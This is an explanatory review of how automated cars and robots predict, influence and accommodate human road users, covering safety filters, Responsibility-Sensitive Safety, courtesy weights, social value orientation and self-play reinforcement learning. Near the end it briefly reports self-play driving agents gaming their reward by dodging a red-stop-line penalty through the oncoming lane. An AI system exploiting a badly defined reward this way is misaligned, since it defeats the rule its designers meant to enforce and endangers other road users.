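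In the merge, the driver's cost is 6 for braking and 100 for holding speed after a cut-in. The chance that the driver fails to brake is therefore

p = 1 / (1 + exp(94β))

This gives 0.9% if β is 0.05 and 13% if β is 0.02. If the machine initially assigns a 90% probability to the higher value, its estimate of p is 2.1%, so it would cut in. But if the driver does something five times as likely under the lower value, such as speeding up slightly, the estimate rises to 5.3% and the machine waits.

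Fisac and colleagues tested the method on a small drone that had to fly past a walking person. They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in a simulation, where the drone used either adjustable confidence or a fixed high or low confidence. In one setting, people walked around a coffee spill that the drone's model didn't include. The adjustable version generally kept further away from them than either fixed version and reached its goal sooner. In another, people walked to a destination that wasn't on the drone's list. All three versions kept similar distances, but the adjustable one was several seconds faster. When people behaved as the model predicted, adjusting the confidence made little difference.

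The drone rejected any plan with more than a 1% chance of collision, but it calculated that chance only for the most dangerous moment. The risk over the whole flight can be higher, and the method relies on frequent replanning to correct for this. The method also assumes that people don't react to the drone, so it gives up the benefits of influencing them.

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, extended the idea to drivers who do react. They use a safety filter that calculates every situation from which the car could no longer avoid a collision if the driver did the worst thing possible. When the car reaches the edge of this unsafe region, the filter takes over. A filter that guards against every physically possible movement intervenes far too often, so theirs ignores movements that are very unlikely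 under a leader-follower model. If the driver stops fitting the model, the filter guards against those movements again.

In a simulated roundabout, the filter was active for 4.7 time steps on average when the driver behaved as the model expected, compared with 23.3 for the fully cautious version. With a distracted driver who didn't react, the two were almost equally active, at 41.7 and 42.1 steps. Neither version had a collision in 20 encounters with each type of driver. When the team removed the confidence estimate and trusted the model completely, the car collided with the distracted driver in 25% of encounters.

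These methods work only if the person departs from the model's predictions early enough for the machine to respond. In the merge, attentive and distracted drivers may both hold their speed until the machine starts to move over. In that case, the machine gets no evidence against its model until it has begun the manoeuvre that depends on that model.

### Keeping an escape open

If the warning may come late, the machine can make only moves it can still abandon. Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, developed a method called SLIDE that lets a robot influence a person only where it still has a safe way out. A predictor lists several ways the person might respond to the robot's plan. SLIDE drops the least likely ones and assumes the person will do whatever is worst for the robot within the remaining range. It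 then chooses movements that can reach the goal without a collision even in that case.

The team tested SLIDE in a simulation where a human arm and a robot arm reach for two mugs and two bottles on a table. The simulated person prefers a different kind of object from the one the robot reaches for, so the robot can steer the person towards a mug by reaching for a bottle. Each row of the results table covers 1,000 trials.

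| Robot's method | Collisions | Reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Worst case over all human movements | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Worst case over movements predicted without the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE takes about a quarter less time but has slightly more collisions. Its collision rate was still only 1.8% when the simulated person never changed their mind, although its predictor had never encountered such a person. The rate rose to 3.8% when the person always went for the object that the robot seemed to be going for, because that behaviour was outside the range the robot was guarding against.

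The collisions also show that the escape isn't guaranteed. A neural network learns an approximate solution because the exact calculation would be too large. Pandya and colleagues trained the predictor on simulated people whose reactions they had designed. A predictor trained on recordings of real people could be overconfident in the way Tang and colleagues describe.

In the merge, an escape makes a wrong model much less dangerous. Suppose the machine can drop back at a cost of 6 if the driver doesn't react. Trying then has an average cost of 1 + 5p, which is below 5 whenever p is less than 80%. The machine no longer needs an accurate estimate of p, but it now tries to cut in on almost everyone, and every driver who reacts has to brake.

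### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A safety rule can avoid predicting the driver's choice. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, at the company Mobileye, proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They point out that no car can guarantee it will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by others can do nothing if they swerve into it. They aim for the automated car never to cause an accident and to be able to compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

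Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, lists its five principles. A car must not hit the car in front or cut in recklessly, and it must treat right of way as something that others give. It must be careful where visibility is limited, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. Engineers turn these principles into a formula for each traffic situation. For two cars in one lane, the gap must be greater than

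d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or greater than zero if d is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time and a is its maximum acceleration. The rear car brakes at a comfortable rate, b, and the front car can brake at up to B.

The formula describes the worst case within these limits, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car accelerates until its response time is over and then brakes. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance and the last is the front car's braking distance. If b is smaller than B, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, so the cars can't collide in between if the gap is positive at both moments.

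Hasuo gives sample values of 0.3 seconds for ρ, 2 m/s² for a, 4 m/s² for b and 8 m/s² for B. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), then

d = 6 + 0.09 + 53.05 − 25 = 34.1 metres

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof that this kind of rule prevents collisions between cars in a lane. The proof depends on the limits, which are a simple model of the driver. A response time of 0.3 seconds may suit an automated car, but in the merge the rear car has a human driver. If that driver needs a full second, the distance grows to 56.5 metres. A driver looking at a phone may need even longer, and then the guarantee no longer holds. By Hasuo's account, an automated car that has followed the principles isn't responsible for an accident, but the people in the other car can still be hurt.

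To keep the guarantee, the car passes up many gaps that human drivers would use. *ScenePilot* (2026) attributes the long distances to the allowance for response time and the assumption of weak braking. RSS also defines a safe sideways distance, and *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation counts as dangerous only if the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too short. The car can therefore drive alongside another without breaking the rules, but once it merges, it needs the full gap in its new lane. In the traffic jam that Bouton and colleagues simulated, the gaps were often about two metres. Even at walking pace, 1.4 metres per second, a driver with a one-second response time needs 3.7 metres, so the car would have to wait for someone to let it in.

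### Safe plans that make others brake

A safety filter checks whether a collision is still avoidable, including by the other driver braking. Suppose the machine merges at 15 metres per second in front of a driver doing 20. With a one-second response time, the formula requires a gap of 67.4 metres. If the gap is 68 metres, the merge is allowed, even though the driver will have to slow down to avoid hitting the machine. The long gap keeps the braking gentle, but the rule doesn't limit how often the machine may do this, and it allows the merge even if the machine could have waited.

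RSS allows this by design. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted cars to drive with agility, because overly defensive cars confuse other drivers and block traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. The rule also does not protect traffic as a whole. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which applies RSS to air taxis, notes that the rule's effect on traffic flow is not guaranteed.

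Filters that use smaller margins, such as the one Tian and colleagues designed, can leave the other driver more to do. If such a filter works perfectly and drivers always brake in time, p is 0 and the machine cuts in at every merge, making the other driver brake each time without ever causing a collision. Pandya and colleagues measured collisions, completed tasks and time, so their results don't show what the simulated person lost by giving up their first choice of object.

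An overly cautious car can have an equally clean record. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested the driving software Autoware Universe in 108 runs in which another vehicle cut in ahead of it. The software had no collisions and passed, but a separate rating classed 98 of the runs as ultra-conservative. The car overbraked the most in 17 low-risk runs, where slowing by less than 1 m/s² would have been enough.

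## Counting the other person's costs

Designers can stop a merging car from making every driver brake for it by including the other drivers' costs in the car's objective. They then have to decide how much weight to give those costs and which of them to count as caused by the car.

### A penalty for making someone worse off

Sun and colleagues add a courtesy term to the car's own cost:

total cost = M + λ × max(0, H − H_alt)

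M and H are the machine's and the driver's costs, as before. H_alt is the lowest cost the driver could have had in some alternative situation, such as one without the car. The term is zero unless the car's plan raises the driver's cost above H_alt, and λ sets the term's weight.

In the merge, an undisturbed driver holds speed at a cost of 0, so H_alt is 0. If the machine cuts in, the driver brakes at a cost of 6, and the machine's total cost is 1 + 6λ. Waiting still costs the machine 5, so it waits when λ is above 2/3, that is, when it counts each unit of the driver's cost as more than two-thirds of a unit of its own.

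The threshold depends on how hard the driver has to brake.

| Driver's cost if the machine cuts in | Weight above which the machine waits |
|---|---|
| 1 (easing off) | 4 |
| 3 | 4/3 |
| 6 (the running example) | 2/3 |
| 12 | 1/3 |

A car with a weight of 1 would still merge in front of a driver who only has to slow down slightly. Sun and colleagues saw this pattern in simulated lane changes. As they raised the weight, the car left a larger gap when it merged in front, and the driver braked less. When the driver approached slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind instead. At a simulated left turn, the selfish car turned across an oncoming driver's path and made them brake, while the courteous car waited in the middle of the intersection.

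Even a weight below 2/3 can change the machine's decision if the driver might not react. Suppose the driver fails to brake with probability p, which costs each party 100. With λ at 0.5, cutting in costs the machine 4 + 146p on average, so it cuts in only if p is below about 0.7%. The selfish machine cut in for any p up to 4%.

These decisions depend on a good estimate of H. If a machine with a weight of 1 estimated H for the hard brake at 3 instead of 6, it would calculate a total of 4 and cut in. Watching people drive can show how they trade delay against discomfort, but not how their discomfort compares with the delay of somebody else's car.

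### Worse off than what?

Sun and colleagues try three alternatives. In the first, the car isn't on the road. In the second, it does whatever suits the other driver best. In the third, it carries on with what it was already doing, such as holding its speed. They consider the absent car a very generous standard, since the car is in fact there. They also doubt that a purely helpful car is the fairest comparison, because it may have a passenger whose needs count too.

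The choice among the three alternatives makes no difference in an ordinary lane change, because the driver would hold the same speed in all of them. It does matter in the team's simulation of a right turn, where a human driver wants to turn right while the automated car comes straight on from the left. The driver could turn immediately if the car were absent or helpful, but would have to slow down if it carried on. The courteous car gave way under the first two alternatives and went first under the third.

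For example, suppose the driver's cost is 0 for turning first and 4 for waiting, the machine's cost is 1 for going first and 3 for slowing down, and λ is 1.

| Alternative | H_alt | Total if the car goes first | Total if the car gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car absent, or there to help | 0 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Car carries on | 4 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

In the bottom row, giving way would leave the driver 4 better off than the alternative would, but the formula doesn't count this benefit. Sun and colleagues designed it that way based on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains. They conclude that a car should give more weight to not causing inconvenience than to doing favours. They also argue that a car that added the driver's whole cost to its own might be too conservative, since it would also count inconvenience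 it hadn't caused.

That last argument depends on the cut-off at zero, because subtracting H_alt alone can't change which plan is best. H_alt is already fixed when the car compares its plans, so subtracting it changes every plan's total by the same amount. Without the cut-off, giving way in the bottom row would total 3 − 4 = −1, and the car would give way there too. When the alternative is a car that is there to help, the cut-off never applies, because no plan can bring the driver's cost below its lowest possible value. The planner then behaves exactly as if it had added λ times the driver's cost.

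The carry-on alternative also has a loophole. Suppose the merging car has already started to move over. Carrying on now means cutting in, so H_alt rises from 0 to 6, and the courtesy term for cutting in falls to 0 however large λ is. A car that recalculates the alternative at every step can therefore treat the situation created by its own move a moment earlier as normal for the other driver.

Courtesy to one person can cause trouble for others. In another simulation, an obstacle blocked the automated car's lane on a two-way road, and the car had to use the oncoming lane to get past while a human driver approached. The selfish car pulled out and made the driver brake, while the courteous one waited. With another car behind it and a high enough weight on courtesy, the automated car backed up to keep that car out of the human driver's way, and finished its own manoeuvre after the driver had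 passed. It considered only the inconvenience to the human driver, so it would block the car behind even if that car also had a person in it. Sun and colleagues say this behaviour may not be practical on real roads, though it could suit places where people have priority over all machines.

### Courtesy in recorded lane changes

If human drivers are already courteous, a model with a courtesy term should describe them better than one without. Sun and colleagues tested this on 153 left lane changes filmed on Interstate 80 in California. They used inverse reinforcement learning on 100 of them to fit two cost functions. Both included speed, smoothness, distance to the target lane and closeness to other cars, and one also had the courtesy term. They then used each cost function to plan the remaining 53 lane changes.

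The version with courtesy produced paths much closer to the real ones, merged less abruptly, and left more room for the driver behind. The result on the 53 new cases matters most, because an extra feature can be expected to improve the fit to the 100 cases used for fitting.

The result is weaker evidence that drivers care about one another, because leaving room behind also protects the merging driver from a rear-end collision. The selfish version also penalised closeness, but Siebinga and colleagues found with a similar model that a penalty with a fixed shape can represent danger badly, and the courtesy term may be making up for that. The test covered only one manoeuvre on one motorway, and it can't show which alternative people have in mind, because all three are the same in a lane change.

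The fitted courtesy weight was 98,900, on a scale where the weight for reaching the target lane was 1. This doesn't mean that drivers are exceptionally considerate, because the features have different units and adding courtesy also changed the other weights. The weight on speed fell from 20,800 to 196, while one of the smoothness weights rose from 580 to 67,000. A designer therefore can't simply copy the courtesy weight into another car.

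### Social value orientation

Psychologists have a standard measure of how much someone cares about another person's outcome, called social value orientation (SVO). Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, brought it into driving. SVO is an angle, φ, and a driver with that angle maximises

cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward

At 0° the driver is egoistic and counts only their own reward. At 45° the driver is prosocial and weighs both rewards equally, and at 90° the driver is altruistic and counts only the other person's reward. A driver with a negative angle is competitive and will accept a lower reward to reduce the other person's.

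Dividing the formula by cos φ gives the driver's own reward plus tan φ times the other's, so an angle is equivalent to a courtesy weight of λ = tan φ. The two differ when the cut-off at zero applies, because SVO does reward favours. The merging machine's threshold of 2/3 becomes an angle of about 34°. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) gives the usual limits for prosocial people as 22.45° and 57.15°. A machine with a typical prosocial angle of 45° would therefore wait, while one with an individualist's angle would cut in. Schwarting and colleagues' summary of the psychology puts about half of people in the prosocial category and about 40% in the individualist one.

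A car estimates other drivers' angles from how they move, much as Li and colleagues' planner infers a driver's level. It treats an angle as more probable when the path predicted from that angle is close to the one the driver takes. While two cars are far apart, the angle hardly affects the path, so the estimate is uncertain. In one simulation, the estimate settled near the true value of 80° once the cars began to interact, then drifted away after the merge.

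Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 recorded merges from US Highway 101. They assumed a Nash equilibrium instead of a leader and a follower.

| Prediction method | Squared position error, relative to the first row |
|---|---|
| Each driver treats the others as obstacles keeping to their lanes | 1.00 |
| Game between selfish drivers | 0.947 |
| Game, with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
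| Game, with the angle updated during the merge | 0.753 |

This work's well-known result is the 25% lower error in the bottom row. The game accounts for only about 5 points of that, and the angle for the rest. Because the errors are squared, the improvement in distance is smaller, roughly 13%.

The angle probably describes what a driver is doing at that moment rather than the driver's character. In one of the merges, the driver in the main lane looked egoistic after two seconds and left no room. After five seconds the same driver dropped back and looked more prosocial, then closed the gap and looked egoistic again. People's values don't change that fast, though the angle is still useful for prediction. Drivers who were merging also looked more competitive than the others, but anyone whose lane is about to end has to push in.

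*SocialDriveGen* (2025) makes two further criticisms. A single angle can't distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one, who cares little about anyone, including themselves. Drivers also usually don't know where another car is going, so they can be considerate only about things they can infer, such as its safety and comfort.

### Predicting others and choosing the car's own conduct

A planner that uses SVO isn't necessarily considerate. Schwarting and colleagues' algorithm estimates everyone else's SVO angle and chooses the car's own independently. A completely selfish car could therefore use the estimates to find generous drivers and cut in front of them, and its predictions would be just as accurate.

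In the merge, estimates of the driver's angle help the machine predict whether the driver will choose to let it in. Braking costs the driver 6 and saves the machine 4, so the driver does it willingly only if their angle is above 56°. If the gap is wider and the driver only has to ease off, at a cost of 1, the threshold drops to 14°. Most drivers would then let the machine in, and a planner that treated them all as selfish would miss the chance to merge.

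The thresholds of 34° for the machine and 56° for the driver add up to 90° because two parties whose angles add up to 90° agree on how much weight to give the machine's cost and how much to give the driver's. They are therefore minimising the same total, and they agree on who should go first. If both were at 20°, each would choose to go first, and if both were at 60°, each would choose to let the other go first.

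Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, found something like this in people. They had 96 participants play 3,456 short games in which one player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, using keys to change speed. Players earned points for going first and lost them for changing speed, and a collision brought both a large penalty. In the games with the best combined scores, the two players' angles quickly reached a sum of about 90°, whereas in games that ended in a collision the sum stayed below 90°. This result is partly built into the method, because the team inferred the angles from how people played, and two players who both race ahead will look selfish. Still, it suggests that the best angle for a machine depends on the person it meets.

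The team then gave large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, three principles: this one, making the outcome predictable early, and recognising who has the advantage. When told only to avoid risk, the models had gone first less often than people do. With the three principles, three of the five models had a lower estimated collision risk than human players and still went first about as often. Smaller models trained from these played live against people and scored nearly four times as much in total as the baseline strategy, and 43% more than pairs of humans. The gain came from all three principles together, so how much SVO contributed is unknown. The experiment also used a key-press game, which lacks most of what makes a real crossing frightening.

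### What people make of considerate machines

Many courteous planners have never been tested with real people. The planner in *Courteous MPC for Autonomous Driving with CBF-inspired Risk Assessment* (2024) kept further from neighbouring cars as its designers raised its courtesy weight, but those cars were simulated or replayed from recordings. As Scarì and colleagues point out, recorded cars don't react, and even simulated drivers that react can't show how a person would feel about the encounter.

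Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, put 50 New York drivers in a virtual-reality simulator with automated cars that behaved in three different ways at intersections. One was meant always to yield, one never yielded, and one decided as the encounter developed, using a neural network trained on human drivers. People found the adaptive car the most relaxing and the least stressful. The car that never yielded was the most stressful, and 20 people called it aggressive. But the yielding car made people hesitate more than either of the others. It crept towards the intersection at a slow, steady speed, and some drivers couldn't tell whether it was waiting for them. One called it "pushy aggressive". A car that stopped early and obviously might have done better, so the study wasn't a clean test of generosity. It also didn't vary a courtesy weight. The result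 shows that a car meant to yield helps other drivers little if they can't tell that it will.

For robots that move among pedestrians, being considerate may mean leaving people alone. Sakamoto and Takeuchi (2026), in *Model of Spatial Human-Agent Interaction with Consideration for Others*, built a virtual robot that tries to hand out objects and estimates from a person's movements whether they want one. An adjustable "consideration" value sets how quickly the robot changes its readiness to engage to match the person's. Participants wearing a headset walked around the virtual robot on a treadmill. When they were only passing, the robot got in their way at a low value but not at a higher one. When they did want an object, the robot came to meet them regardless of the value, which saved them some walking.

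*Look Further* (2026) tested a robot in the hallways of a residential building with 42 people. When they met it head-on, they preferred a version that reacted early over one that reacted only at short range. At a blind corner, where the robot couldn't see them in advance, the early-reacting version had no clear benefit. Some participants preferred to give way themselves and let the robot keep moving smoothly, so a robot that moves aside for them interrupts its own motion to do something they don't want.

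People don't always cooperate more with a more generous agent. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) reports experiments in which people cooperated with AI agents as readily as with humans if the agents acted fairly, but not if they acted selfishly or altruistically.

### Who should set the weight?

Sun and colleagues suggest learning λ from human drivers if the aim is a car exactly as courteous as they are, but warn that a model of how people drive may not be what a car should optimise. They add that designers might want the car to be more courteous than people, especially when nobody is on board. A faithful copy would also behave as people do under pressure. For example, it would be competitive when merging, as human drivers appear to be. Schwarting and colleagues say that a car's angle could change with the situation and become more competitive during a merge,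 though they also see reasons to make it prosocial.

Another option is to ask passengers how they want the car to drive. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 students drove in a simulator and later rode in simulated automated cars with four driving styles, one of which was a disguised copy of their own. Overall, they preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). On each task, 80 to 93% chose the style they believed was closest to theirs, but 46 to 67% were wrong about which one that was.

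This gives designers some room, since people may accept a gentler car and think it drives as they do. But the preference varied with the task, and in one task the average choice was more aggressive than the participants' own driving. The sample was also small, and the simulator didn't move. More fundamentally, Basu and colleagues measured defensiveness by features such as following distance and speed in turns. A passenger may like a large gap because it feels safe, without caring about the driver behind.

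People may also choose differently when they decide in advance. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) found in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* that people program their cars to be more cooperative than they are when driving themselves. The experiments had 1,225 volunteers, according to the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*. In the first, described in Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, 96 Americans played ten rounds of a social dilemma in groups of four. The half who programmed their decisions beforehand were more likely to make the unselfish choice than the half who decided on the spot.

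De Melo and colleagues' explanation is that programming makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that the effect appeared in the first experiment regardless of people's social values, and in a later one even when they could change their program between rounds. This suggests that people might behave better when programming a car than when driving it. However, the choice in these experiments was whether to turn off the car's air conditioning for the sake of the environment. Nobody had to give way to another driver and risk being late for work, which is quite a different sacrifice from being slightly too warm.

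Letting owners set the weight also risks a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each person is in the merging car half the time and in the main lane the other half. If all the cars wait, each person's average cost is 2.5. If they all cut in, it is 3.5. But whatever the others do, an owner who switches from waiting to cutting in lowers their own cost by 4 each time they merge. Each owner therefore has a reason to choose a selfish car, and everyone ends up worse off than if all the cars waited.

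*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* makes a similar argument about unavoidable crashes. It cites a survey in which 76% of people preferred cars that would save the most lives. But on a scale up to 100, their willingness to buy was 50 for a car that would protect them and their family and 19 for one that would sacrifice them. Much more is at stake in those choices than in letting someone merge, and people may be more generous when they would lose only a few seconds, as De Melo and colleagues' volunteers suggest.

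Simulations also support a common standard. In *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)*, giving every car the same courtesy level mostly worked better than a mixture with the same average, and courteous cars could benefit themselves too, particularly in heavy traffic. But too high a standard can slow traffic as a whole. In the commuter traffic simulated in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025), fully altruistic cars cut human drivers' travel times by only 0.27% and lengthened their own by 23%.

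The setting could also change with experience. In *Autonomous Driving Decision Making Strategies Based on Social Value Orientation*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) adjust a car's SVO in real time using human feedback. This doesn't settle whose feedback counts, because a passenger who is running late and another driver who has to brake will want different settings. Hauber, Preis and Engeln write in *Calibrating Autonomous Vehicles' Prosociality in Interaction with Human Road Users* that there is little real-world evidence on when and towards whom automated cars should be considerate. Their field study in San Francisco consists of 13 observations and 28 interviews.

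For now, manufacturers mostly decide for themselves how considerately their cars drive. eDriving's *New study highlights a gap in current automated driving system regulations* summarises a report by SWOV, a Dutch road safety institute, which found that regulators don't yet require automated cars to drive considerately or test whether they do. According to the report, existing simulations and road trials are also poorly suited to detecting inconsiderate driving.

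## Driving policies learned by reinforcement learning

The planners described so far work out each move while driving, usually from a prediction of what the other driver will do. A car can instead follow a policy, a function that turns what the car observes directly into a probability for each possible action. In reinforcement learning, the policy starts by acting more or less at random in a simulator. The training algorithm then makes an action more likely whenever it led to more reward than expected. The quantity to maximise is the average of

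r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + …

where r(t) is the reward at step t, and γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A driving policy learned by reinforcement learning can come to anticipate people without containing any model of them. Suppose that drivers in a merge who are about to make room usually ease off first, and that 98% of the drivers who ease off go on to brake for the self-driving car, while only half of the others do. Cutting in then brings an average penalty of 2.98 if the driver has eased off and 50.5 if not. Waiting brings a penalty of 5 or 6, so training makes the policy cut in after a driver eases off and wait otherwise. If a nudge towards the lane tends to make drivers ease off, the policy can also learn to nudge, even though its objective has no term for influencing people.

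Simulated experience also avoids the bias in recordings of human merges, because the policy tries actions itself and the simulator shows what follows. But this experience describes only the simulated drivers, so what the policy learns depends heavily on how they behave. In self-play, these drivers are copies of the policy, so they improve as it does, and nobody has to write a driver model.

### A selfish reward and 1.6 billion kilometres

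In the largest demonstration, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a policy in a simulator called Gigaflow (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). Up to 150 agents at a time drove to random destinations on variations of eight maps. The agents covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

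| Event or behaviour | Effect on the agent's reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 |
| Hitting a vehicle or pedestrian | −(0 to 3), and a further −0.1 for each metre per second of speed |
| Leaving the road | −(0 to 3) |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −(0 to 1) |
| Accelerating, braking or turning too sharply | Up to −0.1 for each limit exceeded, at every step |
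| Keeping to the lane and its direction | Small rewards, with penalties for straying |
| Moving forward at more than 2.5 m/s | Small reward |
| Reversing | Small penalty |
| Time spent moving | Very small penalty |

Every part of the reward concerns the agent's own drive. If an agent makes another brake hard, the other agent receives the penalty for discomfort. The agents all use one neural network but don't share a reward, because each action is credited only with what happens to the agent that took it.

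Each agent draws its own weights from the ranges in the table at the start of a run and receives them as an input, so the same network can drive timidly or recklessly. An agent with a collision weight near 0 receives little penalty for a slow crash. Agents can see one another's positions and speeds but not one another's weights or destinations, so each has to drive without knowing what the others intend.

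Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also made up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason. In the merge, a selfish machine waits if more than about 4% of drivers fail to react, so a few erratic drivers can make it more careful. The effect in Gigaflow is probably weaker, since the inattentive agents missed other vehicles only occasionally.

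### Learning to yield and merge

In one test, an accident blocked all but one lane of a motorway. After 0.1% of the training, the agents avoided one another, but only those already near the open lane got past. After 10%, agents from every lane merged and got through reliably. In another test, the policy turned left across an oncoming car's path if that car yielded, and otherwise waited for it to pass. The reward had no term for yielding or merging.

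To encourage patience, however, the designers switched off the time penalty for stationary agents, such as those waiting at a junction. They also kept red lights to ten seconds or less, because an agent that discounts later rewards has an incentive to run a long light.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then ran the policy on three standard tests without further training. Each earlier system in the table was built or trained for one test.

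| Test | Self-play policy | Best earlier system | Other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 | Rule-based, with staged events |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 | Rule-based, starting from recorded positions |
| Waymax | 99.16 | 94.3 | Rule-based, following recorded paths |

On Waymax, the policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, and the team judged that it could have avoided only five of those collisions. In long runs among copies of itself, with everyone's weights set for safety, it drove about 3 million kilometres between incidents. The paper compares this with the 829,000 kilometres that American drivers average per police-reported crash, but the conditions differ because the policy shared the road only with careful copies of itself.

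### What copies can show about people

In nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars start from recorded positions, but a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model controls their speed. The paper's description of the policy as driving amidst human drivers is therefore an overstatement. The formula makes a car accelerate towards a preferred speed and brake for anything ahead in its lane. Such a car is never distracted and never closes a gap to keep someone out, so a policy can easily cut in front of it. On Waymax, the self-play policy covered 7% more distance than the human drivers it replaced.

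On Waymo's test of realism, the policy scored 0.26 for speed, while recorded human driving scored 0.56. For how quickly vehicles turned, it scored 0.51, much closer to the human score of 0.56. The pedestrians it trained with were even less lifelike than the drivers. As *SHRED* (2026) points out, everyone in Gigaflow follows the same vehicle physics, so pedestrians move like very small cars. *SHRED* trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, with separate physics and rewards for each.

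A policy may not need to train against copies of itself to score well on such tests. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single car among recorded and rule-based traffic, and the two performed about equally on average over six evaluations, although the self-play versions had twice as many training updates. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to policies that drive from images and adapts them to real-world images. This helps a car recognise what is around it, but does not help it predict whether a driver will make room.

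### Conventions that people don't share

Self-play can go wrong even if every agent becomes very skilled, because the merge has two stable outcomes and the agents need to agree only with each other. Suppose every car starts by choosing between two actions with equal probability. Merging cars either cut in or wait, and cars in the main lane either brake or hold their speed. The average penalty is 50.5 for cutting in and 5.5 for waiting, so merging cars learn to wait. It is 4.5 for braking and 50 for holding speed, so cars in the main lane learn to brake.

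Merging cars and cars in the main lane are now both too cautious, and one side will change. Once fewer than about 3% of merging cars cut in, cars in the main lane do better by holding speed, and merging cars end up waiting. But if more than 95% of cars in the main lane are braking before cutting in becomes that rare, merging cars do better by cutting in, and the opposite convention forms. The outcome depends on which side learns faster. The second convention is worse for the cars overall, but no car can gain by abandoning it alone.

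If a policy trained with copies of itself learned to go when human drivers expect it to wait, it would have a perfect record among the copies but would crash when it met a human driver who expected it to wait. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, note that agents also have no prior reason to prefer one side of the road. They add that copies may drive much closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow, since each can rely on the other to respond as it would.

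In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow's results on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their agents learned to avoid each other without learning the local right-of-way rule. In 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road that was supposed to give way, there were no collisions, but the car on the main road yielded in 59% of cases. Hiding the line that marked who should yield changed the outcome in only one encounter.

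The policy also behaved inconsistently towards pedestrians. It stopped in 39% of scenes where someone was waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it drove through in front of them in 15% of scenes. In CARLA, it sometimes pulled out to pass a car while another was coming the other way. It and the oncoming car both braked in time, but neither gave way, so both stayed where they were.

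Sisask and colleagues used networks about a tenth the size of Apple's and much less simulated driving, and their agents scored far lower on CARLA, so some of these faults may disappear with scale. Even with more training, though, the agents may not learn the priority rule that people in Tartu use, because their reward doesn't depend on who yields. Even a rule that is in the reward can fail if the designers define it badly. Some agents avoided the penalty for crossing a red stop line by driving around it in the oncoming lane.

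### Tying the policy to human driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky keep self-play but penalise the policy for departing from human habits. They first train a simple imitator on 30 minutes of recorded driving. During self-play, the policy then maximises its reward minus λ × D, where

D = Σ τ(a) log(τ(a) / π(a))

Here τ(a) is the probability that the imitator would take action a, π(a) is the probability that the policy would, and the sum runs over all actions. Suppose people wait in 90% of merges like this one. D is 0 for a policy that also waits 90% of the time, 0.37 for one that waits half the time and 3.8 for one that waits only 1% of the time. The penalty is therefore largest when the policy almost never does what people usually do.

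To test the result, they placed the policy among recorded drivers, who follow their original paths whatever it does.

| Training | Scenes | Collisions among copies | Collisions among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | Used in training | 4.0% | 24.2% |
| Self-play with human data | Used in training | 3.0% | 10.1% |
| Self-play alone | New | 8.9% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with human data | New | 6.4% | 14.7% |

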